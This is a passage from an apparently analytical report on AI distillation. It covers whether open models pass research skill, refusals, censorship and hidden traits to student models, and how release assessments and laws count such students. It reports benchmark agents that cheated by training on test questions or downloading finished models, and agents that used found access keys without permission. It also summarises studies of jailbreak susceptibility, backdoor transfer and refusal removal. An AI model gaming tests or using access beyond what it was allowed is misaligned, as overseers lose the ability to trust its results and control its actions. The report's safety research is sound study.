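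So the students learned to keep an experiment going, a useful but more routine part of research. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments, not to explore or find new ideas. The training tasks also used MLGym's format, so familiarity with the format may explain part of the gain on MLGym, though not the gain on MLAgentBench.

GPT-5 is closed, but the researchers also tried an open model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher. It produced 6,000 trajectories on the same tasks, and 2,100 passed the filter. Students trained on these scored 3.0% higher at 8B and 3.2% higher at 14B, averaged over three evaluation runs. The 8B result is very uncertain because the score rose clearly in one run, fell in another and stayed level in the third. The 14B score rose in all three runs, but only slightly.

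The smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that open models teach research badly, because Qwen3-32B was much weaker than the open models of late 2026 and supplied about an eighth as many trajectories as GPT-5. The pipeline also wasn't fully open, since GPT-5 had created and checked all the tasks.

### How well open models do research

An open model has to be reasonably good at research to contribute much by either route. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a task close to what developers do. An agent has ten hours and one H100 chip to train a small base model to do as well as possible on a particular test. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, code, function calling, writing and health. The base models score a weighted average of 7.5% without further training, while their developers' own post-trained versions average 51.1%.

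When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%. The table gives later scores from the model cards for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Agent's model | Weights | Zhipu's figures | Moonshot's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 39.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2 | 34.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 32.9 | 34.1 |
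| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7 | 34.3 |

The best open model came within two points of Fable 5, but differences of a few points mean little here. K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol in one column and loses in the other. Moonshot ran its own tests of K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using not H100s but H20s, chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Zhipu replaced the benchmark's automatic check for outside AI services with a review by a language model, because the automatic check had raised false alarms. Neither company lists a score for DeepSeek's V4, and the figures predate newer closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

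High scores can also reflect narrow training. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on function calling. Google's own version scored 67%, but it had to do well on many kinds of task. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Others found access keys for AI services and used them without permission to generate training data, in effect deciding to distil another model.

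GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all of its improvement to post-training. The model gained eight points on PostTrainBench and rose from 4.6% to 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where agents can work for up to ten hours. In a statement quoted by Constellation Research, Zhipu said it had built training tasks around how people carry out engineering and research. Post-training, the stage at which developers usually distil, evidently can improve skill at this kind of research. But Zhipu doesn't say whether it used another model's trajectories.

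A better harness can help as much as a better model. Left to themselves, agents tend to start with supervised fine-tuning and then keep adjusting it. *TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses this with a harness that first lists possible methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training at a time so the agent can see what each change did. With this harness, GLM-5.2 scored 39.0% instead of 31.7%, and it switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time instead of 9.5%. The harness came out months after the model's weights, and an assessment of GLM-5.2 in an ordinary harness would have missed this improvement.

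Results on other research tasks are mixed. MLE-bench Lite consists of 22 machine-learning competitions, and MiniMax (2026) reports that its M2.7 model won medals in 66.6% of them on average. This matches Gemini 3.1 but is below GPT-5.4's 71.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's 75.7%. On MLS-Bench-Lite, another machine-learning benchmark, Moonshot reports a score of 48.3% for K3, between Fable 5's 49.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.2%.

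Open models are further behind at judging research. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for errors in mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the errors, GLM-5.3 found 51.5%, and K3 found 48.8%. Six open models combined found fewer than GPT-6 Astra did alone. The gap was much smaller for the 47 most serious errors, of which GPT-6 Astra found 45 and GLM-5.3 found 42. The test covered only mathematics, but an AI researcher needs similar care to notice that an apparent improvement comes from a faulty experiment.

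There is less evidence on reproducing AI papers. Zhipu lists no such test for GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives an example from astrophysics instead. K3 took about two hours to reproduce a known set of relations between properties of neutron stars, which Moonshot says would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Moonshot chose this example itself, so it doesn't show how often K3 would succeed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot's introduction to that model emphasises coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

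### When a model helps build the next one

PostTrainBench also measures the labour route on a small scale, because the agent's work improves another model. In the TrainExplorer experiments, a Zhipu model trained base models from three other developers, Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face, and raised their average score from 7.5% to 39.0%. But the base models had at most 4 billion parameters, the agent trained each one for a single test, and the results were well below what the models' own developers achieved.

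Developers describe much larger AI contributions to their flagship models, but measure them less. MiniMax says an internal version of M2.7 built software that the company's researchers use to run experiments. In the reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes faults. MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow. It doesn't say how it measured that share or how much longer M2.7 would have taken to build without the agent.

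MiniMax reports that M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving the harness in which a model writes code, and that performance on the company's internal tests rose by 30%. The improvements included better sampling settings, more specific instructions and a way to detect when the model was repeating itself. These changes affect how a model runs, not its weights. MiniMax published M2.7's weights, so others can use it for similar work, but a student trained on its text would not inherit the improved harness.

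Moonshot says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let a developer do more training with the same chips. Moonshot gave K3 up to 24 hours to complete a set of four kernel tasks, and found it competitive with Fable 5. That result makes the company's claim plausible, but Moonshot doesn't say how much faster K3's own training became.

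Some products of this work can spread without the model. Along with K3's weights, Moonshot published parts of its infrastructure, including fast attention kernels and tools for running many agents at once, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six software packages under permissive licences, including the sandbox system used for K3's reinforcement learning. If K3 helped write the published kernels, a developer could benefit from its work without running it. K3 wrote two of the six packages itself, a compiler and a chip design, but Moonshot labels these as demonstrations.

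Outsiders would have trouble detecting the labour route. A successor built with an open model's help needn't have learned any of its phrases, in which case a method like SCOUT would find none, and a description of the training data may not mention who wrote the graders. The public studies show that developers use models for this work, though often closed ones. GPT-5 built the tasks for ML-AutoResearch, and Raoof and colleagues used small and large versions of GPT-5 to choose which tasks to train on.

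The main objection, which follows from Epoch AI's argument about compute, is that researchers still need chips to run experiments, however capable their agents are. But better research can get more out of the same chips. GLM-5.2, for example, gained seven points with the TrainExplorer harness while still limited to one chip and ten hours. Saving labour also helps. If an agent did 30% to 50% of all research work, the same staff could do 1.4 to 2 times as much, though with compute unchanged, Tadepalli's formula gives progress that is only 22% to 46% faster (1.43^0.55 and 2^0.55). That would be valuable to a small developer, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

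### The missing experiment

No published experiment cleanly tests whether distillation from a strong open model passes on research ability. Not all developers of open models report how good their models are at AI research. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling, for example, lists scores for software engineering and tool use but none for AI research. OpenAI did test gpt-oss for self-improvement, but its study of how dangerous the model could become after further training covered only biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can't work out the answer from what developers publish about training. DeepSeek's paper on V4 is more than 50 pages long, but Raoof and colleagues found only two paragraphs on the model's training data.

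A proper test would start with several copies of one base model, split into three groups. Researchers would fine-tune the first group on a strong open model's research trajectories, the second on an older open model's trajectories for the same tasks, and the third on an equal amount of ordinary software work. They would then give every student the same chips and time to work on unfamiliar research problems. Comparing the first group with the second would show how much the newer teacher added, and comparing it with the third would show whether the students had learned anything specific to research. To find out whether the ability carries over to later generations, the researchers would also need to train another round of models on the best students' trajectories.

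The test would need many runs. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the 8B student gained an average of 0.03 points on MLGym's scale, with a standard error of about 0.07 across three runs. If the results kept varying that much, distinguishing a gain of that size from noise would take roughly 70 runs. Fine-tuning would be cheap, since each of Raoof and colleagues' 8B students took 160 GPU hours, or about $320. Generating the trajectories would cost more, because the teacher has to run real experiments. If each trajectory took one chip an hour, 34,000 of them would cost about $68,000.

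## Whether safeguards and faults pass from teacher to student

Developers train most models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons, and they consider those refusals when they judge whether a model is safe to release. But a student trained on a teacher's mathematics and code may get no examples of refusals. If abilities pass to students and refusals don't, a reassuring assessment of the teacher is little evidence that its students are safe. Students might also pick up a teacher's faults, such as political censorship, without anyone intending it.

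### Refusals after training on reasoning traces

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to models before and after training on reasoning. The models included s1.1, a set of Qwen models fine-tuned on only 1,000 reasoning traces, and the students DeepSeek trained from R1. The models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests before the training and 60% to 95% after it.

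When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests, they still labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the model's reasoning contained an excuse for helping. When one model was asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, its reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences. The common phrases in these excuses did not appear in s1.1's training data, so s1.1 can't simply have copied them from its teacher.

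Later studies also found losses, though their sizes varied widely. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with matching chat models on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 distilled traces that contained nothing harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

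| Study | Models | Test | Before or without reasoning training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | R1's students, s1.1 and others | StrongREJECT | under 5 | 60–95 |
| Kini and colleagues | Distilled models | HADES | 20 | 80 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | HEx-PHI | 10.0 | 20.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | HEx-PHI | 13.3 | 25.3 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests use different prompts and standards for what counts as harmful. Zhu and colleagues also failed to reproduce the pattern in a 14B Qwen model, Google's Gemma 3 or Mistral's Ministral 3. So the loss is common but not inevitable, and a developer can't predict its size without testing the student.

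DeepSeek started most of R1's own students from base models, which had not been through the usual safety training and so had few refusals to lose. For these students, it is more useful to ask whether they learned to refuse from R1. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives average scores for the six students and for all seven models including R1. The students refused 59% and 51% of risky requests on two measures and gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time. If these are simple averages, R1 refused about 68% and 67% and gave harmful answers about 0.7% of the time. The students acquired some of R1's caution, or had it already, but anyone who relied on R1's score would have underestimated how often they gave harmful answers by a factor of more than four.

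Not all of this comes from distillation. Yong and Bach saw the same behaviour in UniReason, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that training on logic and commonsense puzzles generally increased misbehaviour too. Learning to reason seems to make models more willing to comply, regardless of where the reasoning came from.

One weakness does seem to come from the teacher. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determines whether R1's 8B Llama student will refuse. The same opening sentences had similar effects on R1's 7B Qwen student. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually. The two students come from different model families but share a teacher, which suggests that they learned the form of R1's deliberation without all of its function.

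### How easily developers can restore refusals

Training on a few safety examples can repair much of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics or science. In about 37% of its safe responses, it still made excuses before declining. In the Chinese tests, safety training raised the R1 students' two refusal rates to 67% and 66%, roughly R1's own level.

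The teacher's own safe answers may not be good enough examples, though. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students fine-tuned on safe responses written by R1. Attacks on these students still often succeeded, because many of the traces reached a safe answer through risky reasoning, for instance without noticing the danger. Removing every such trace would have left 6.6% of the data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's refusals became easier to jailbreak and worse at arithmetic. Dropping the borderline refusals fixed much of the jailbreak problem but not the arithmetic problem. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports more consistent safety gains from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning on safety examples.

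Restoring refusals is therefore cheap for a developer who wants them. The teacher's developer has no say in whether the student's developer bothers.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), they told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and the copy came to prefer owls.

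It works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to the shared starting weights. That changes the model's outputs by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, measured by squared error, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

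Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the step carries the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards the trait. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student nearly the same vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of the acquired preference. Other models represent the same concept along different directions, so training them on the numbers transfers little of the trait.

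By this reasoning, R1's Llama and Qwen students were poor candidates for subliminal learning, since R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, which has a different design and different pretraining. Sky-T1 was a much better candidate, because it and its teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, both descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Belonging to the same family isn't enough, because a 7B Qwen student and a 32B Qwen teacher have networks of different shapes and so can't share starting weights. The closest match is in multi-teacher distillation, where a company makes its specialist teachers from copies of the student.

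Later work has found exceptions to the rule about shared weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that animal preferences passed through number sequences between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size and design, though the effect was much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and among those the median rise was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design, only 14% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

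On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's text, carried preferences across models more consistently, succeeding in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This is mainly a concern with open-weight teachers and a company's own models. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this as possible when the prompts cover many subjects, as they would in a large set of general traces. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out that theories based on shared starting weights can't explain transfer across families.

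Researchers disagree about how robust the original effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, often faded when they changed the instructions given to the student, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

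*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of traits other than a harmless liking for owls: a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, and improved letter counting. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up. Hidden traits seem a much smaller worry than lost refusals for a Llama student of R1, but a developer who distils between closely matched models shouldn't assume that filtering the text removes such traits.

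### Censorship

Political censorship in Chinese models is a real trait that can be used to test whether faults pass from teacher to student. *R1dacted* (2025) describes 10,030 English questions, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests, that R1 evaded or answered with stock praise of China. DeepSeek's six students learned R1's reasoning but almost none of its censorship, censoring between 0.15% and 0.30% of the questions, or 15 to 30 each. V3 censored 13.4%.

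The most likely reason is that few of the students' training samples touched the subject. *R1dacted* tested the effect of including such samples by fine-tuning a 7B Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 such answers, the student censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. It also began to censor other Chinese topics, but its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so someone who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

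Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, studied a newer teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They work at CTGT, which sells distilled models to businesses and so has an interest in showing that distillation is safe. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the teacher's financial reasoning, running the teacher on their own machines so that no outside service could filter its answers. They then asked each model 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with one about a similar event elsewhere, such as the Tiananmen massacre with the Gwangju massacre. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

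On the 76 most political pairs, the teacher scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese question than on the question paired with it. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 points after. Pairing the questions is a strength of the design because it separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

But the training text was about finance and the student came from a different model family, so both the *R1dacted* results and the theory of subliminal learning would predict little transfer. The student may not have learned much from DeepSeek, because a version trained on its own corrected answers did just as well at financial reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that ability transferred while censorship didn't. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, also notes that the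 experiment tested only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. R1's students are better evidence because they clearly gained ability from their teacher.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Thinking Machines' Inkling, which learned partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how far a student's safeguards can differ from its teacher's. FORTRESS tests whether models refuse requests related to weapons and violence, and whether they still answer harmless requests that look similar. StrongREJECT consists of unambiguously harmful requests. Thinking Machines published the scores as percentages, where higher is better.

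| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, harmful requests | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Inkling, the student, failed on 22.0% of the harmful FORTRESS requests, while K2.5, its teacher, failed on 45.9%. Inkling was slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but the difference was far too small to explain the gap. K2.5 did slightly better on StrongREJECT, so anyone who saw only that result would have thought it at least as safe as Inkling.

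These scores can't rule out that K2.5's weaknesses pass to a student, because Inkling's different base model, other teachers and long reinforcement learning obscure K2.5's influence, as they did on the capability tests. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling on safety data, to its own specification of safe behaviour, and taught it to answer directly on subjects that other models censor. The comparison does show that a developer that does this much additional training can produce a student considerably more resistant to misuse than one of its teachers. It doesn't show whether the same is true for a small developer that only fine-tunes on K2.5's traces.

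### What the teacher's assessment can predict

A teacher's refusal rate is a poor guide to how often its students will refuse. R1's students gave harmful answers more often than R1 did, while Inkling refused more than its teacher, K2.5. A student's refusals depend more on what its developer does after distillation, which the teacher's assessor can't know in advance.

The teacher's refusals could still limit what its students learn, because a model that won't discuss how to make a weapon won't write traces on the subject for a student to train on. This is a real barrier when the teacher is a closed model. But as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone can fine-tune the safeguards out of an open model, and people have already done so for thousands of open text models. They could then use the altered copy to generate the traces. An assessor who wants to know what students might learn should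 therefore measure the teacher's abilities with its refusals removed.

An assessor can also examine the text itself. Thirty censored answers among about a thousand examples were enough to make a student censor a topic, and fifty careful ones restored a student's refusals. An assessor who sampled the traces that others are likely to use and trained a small student on them would learn more about such effects than from the teacher's own scores. Hidden traits need a separate check when the student will start from the same weights as the teacher. The teacher's developer is often best placed to do this, because many of those students will be its own next models.

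## What release assessments, company frameworks and laws count

Developers of open-weight models used to report little about misuse beyond how often a model refused harmful requests. Since 2025, a few have also removed a model's refusals, and sometimes trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, before deciding whether to publish the weights. They run these tests on copies of the model they plan to release, so the tests don't cover student models that start from different weights and learn from the released model's text. The law mostly doesn't cover such students either.

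### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computation, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

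OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. OpenAI next trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI compared it with three open models (an updated R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

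The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally stronger than other open models, but on most tests at least one of them already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version roughly matched o3 and was 3 to 5 points ahead of R1 with a browser. The cybersecurity training barely helped. No model completed the simulated network attacks without hints, and most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier.

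OpenAI gave this extra training only to its own model. The other open models might also have improved with it, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

The study includes one small distillation experiment, with gpt-oss as the student. OpenAI had a precursor of o3 solve hacking puzzles, then fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful attempts, but it didn't improve. However, gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less to gain than a base model would. The experiment also didn't test how much a weaker model would gain from training on gpt-oss's own text. Others have since used gpt-oss as a teacher.

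OpenAI's safety policy also covers self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to advance AI research. The study left this out because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and a little fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that. This was reasonable in August 2025 but would be hard to defend for the leading open models of late 2026, one of which scored within two points of Claude Fable 5 at training small models.

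OpenAI's own tests could measure only one model at one date, but it also warned that a series of open releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any clear jump. It advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

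### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines did a similar test for Inkling in July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that, because Inkling was not at the frontier, the main question was whether it would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or how easily it could be customised, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

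Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling for knowledge of weapons and hacking, general misuse and harmful content in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tested the model before release. FAR.AI, for example, tried to draw out dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what other open models gave. This test was narrower than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines describes training the model to stop refusing, but not training it to improve at biology or hacking.

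Thinking Machines concluded in its model card that Inkling posed no risk of "material uplift beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". This is plausible, because stronger open models such as GLM-5.2 were already available. But that ecosystem also included Kimi K2.5, one of Inkling's teachers, so the capabilities Inkling gained from K2.5 could count as uplift only where Inkling surpassed K2.5.

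Readers could not learn of this connection from the card. It describes some of the training data as "synthetically generated or augmented" but doesn't name a teacher model, although the company named K2.5 elsewhere. It gives scores for refusals but none for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, complained that the card was much shorter than those American developers usually publish, and that the separate document on training data contained "almost nothing of interest".

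### What company frameworks use as a baseline

Several developers have published general rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, applies to both open and closed releases. It considers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is "net new" if people could not already cause it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. This condition is close to a pre-AI baseline, so a rival's release doesn't make Meta's next model look safer. Meta also tests a group of comparable models, but mainly to put its results in context.

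Before publishing weights, Meta trains the model in the relevant risk areas to estimate the most it could do. Meta gives versions with minor fine-tuning or new tools the same risk level as the original. These rules address the risk that someone improves Meta's model. They don't extend its risk level to a student model built on another company's base model, because the student doesn't count as a modified version of Meta's model.

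A student model could exceed a risk threshold that its teacher stayed under. In one of Meta's first cybersecurity checks, a model counts as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. Suppose a teacher has a 10% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt. It would solve about 65% within ten attempts and pass the check. If a student trained on only the teacher's correct attempts reached 15%, it would solve about 80% and need further testing. The 10% and 15% rates are invented, but training on checked answers is one known way for a student to surpass its teacher.

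Meta's framework also covers AI research, including a scenario in which development speeds up until new capabilities appear "faster than the organization's evaluation processes" can handle. That wording fits a company using a model internally. After an open release, many other organisations could use the same ability to speed up development, with much weaker evaluation processes than Meta's.

In October 2026 Meta released an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the release thresholds of the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", apparently a newer set of rules. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later. That is more than it published in 2025, when Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticised it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025)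 for releasing its most advanced open models that year with no public assessment against its own framework.

Zhipu co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They advise developers to compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, and to set stricter capability limits than they would for a closed model. They also advise developers to consider everything a well-resourced group could extract from the weights by modifying them. They list distillation among the possible modifications, but as a way to remove safeguards rather than to pass on abilities.

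They do address risks that accumulate. Developers should periodically review whether "cumulative capability trends" call for a different release threshold, and should retest a model after a material change in its data, training, design, tools or form of release. But these are all changes to the developer's own model, so a strong student model appearing elsewhere would not trigger a new test.

The framework also leaves out how openness affects loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. That is not very reassuring, because for AI research ability, at least, nobody has done the experiment that would show whether a strong open model passes that ability to its students.

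| Developer or model | Main baseline | Altered versions considered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Open and closed models of 2025 | Refusals removed, then trained in biology or hacking |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Existing open-weight models | Refusals removed |
| Meta | A world without general-purpose AI | Refusals removed, then trained in the risk area |
| Zhipu and Concordia AI | Existing tools and closed models | Many kinds, including distillation to remove safeguards |

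Williams and colleagues found that some companies go further, allowing themselves to reduce their safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that doing so would hardly change total risk. The researchers object that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. One careless release could also lead many companies to relax their safeguards at once.

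The reasoning is even weaker for models used as teachers. If one of two equally capable open models is better at programming and the other at biology, a student trained on both can learn more than it would from either alone. An assessment that treats the second model as a substitute for the first would miss this.

### Where the law draws its lines

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training computation to decide which models need the most attention. Distillation lets a developer reach a given ability with far less computation, so a capable student model can fall well below the legal thresholds.

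The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The act exempts open models from some other duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Under the act's recitals, training computation includes synthetic data generation as well as pretraining and fine-tuning.

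A separate EU rule covers people who modify someone else's model. If they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, they become the modified model's "provider", with a provider's duties. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest testing for this by whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes the law as mainly requiring developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks.

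The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law.

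The table applies these tests to a new student built like DeepSeek's 32B Qwen model, using the estimates given earlier for its cost.

| Rule | Test | The student |
|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | About 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, becoming a provider | More than a third of the base model's computation, or 9.3 × 10²³ | About 2 × 10²¹ |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | About 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
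| New York, June 2025 text | Teacher above 10²⁶ operations, and student above $5 million | Teacher at 4 × 10²⁴, student under $70,000 |

The student falls below every threshold, including New York's with or without the distillation clause. The EU's numerical test for modifiers seems particularly unsuited to distillation. Fine-tuning on GLM-4.7's trajectories nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's average score on seven agent tests, which looks like a significant change in capabilities, but it took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the base model. The Commission can still classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, but someone would have to notice the model first.

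Counting the teacher's training as well would not solve the problem. Adding all of R1's training computation brings the student to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, still under the EU threshold. If the teacher were much larger, the same rule would cover all of its students, including tiny ones that can do little except contest mathematics. Computation thresholds may also fail to cover the models they were meant to cover. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

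California's law comes close to a fixed baseline in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can readily get from sources other than AI models of this kind, so a developer can't rely on that exclusion just because another such model provides the same information. The definition covers the risk that a developer's model would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. A court might decide that a teacher model contributed materially to harm done with its student, but lawyers would have to argue about how much of the student's ability came from the teacher, which researchers can rarely establish.

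### Testing a model as a teacher

An assessor could measure this directly, by training students before the release. The following design is a proposal, not an established procedure:

1. Choose the base models, training method, budget and tasks in advance, along with the size of gain that would cause concern.
2. Remove the refusals from the candidate model and from the best existing open teacher.
3. Have both teachers answer the same questions and attempt the same agent tasks, producing equal amounts of text.
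4. Fine-tune copies of several base models on each teacher's output, repeating each run with different random settings.
5. Test all the students on tasks relevant to serious risks, and test the teachers and the untrained base models too.

The first step matters because an assessor who can choose the comparison after testing can usually find one that makes the candidate look harmless. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recommends specifying the imagined attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The profile covers the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For a test of teaching, the assessor would also need to specify which base models and public datasets the attacker could use.

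In the second step, the assessor would have to try several existing open models as teachers in a small preliminary round. The model with the highest scores may not be the best teacher, as the OpenThoughts experiments showed with R1 and QwQ.

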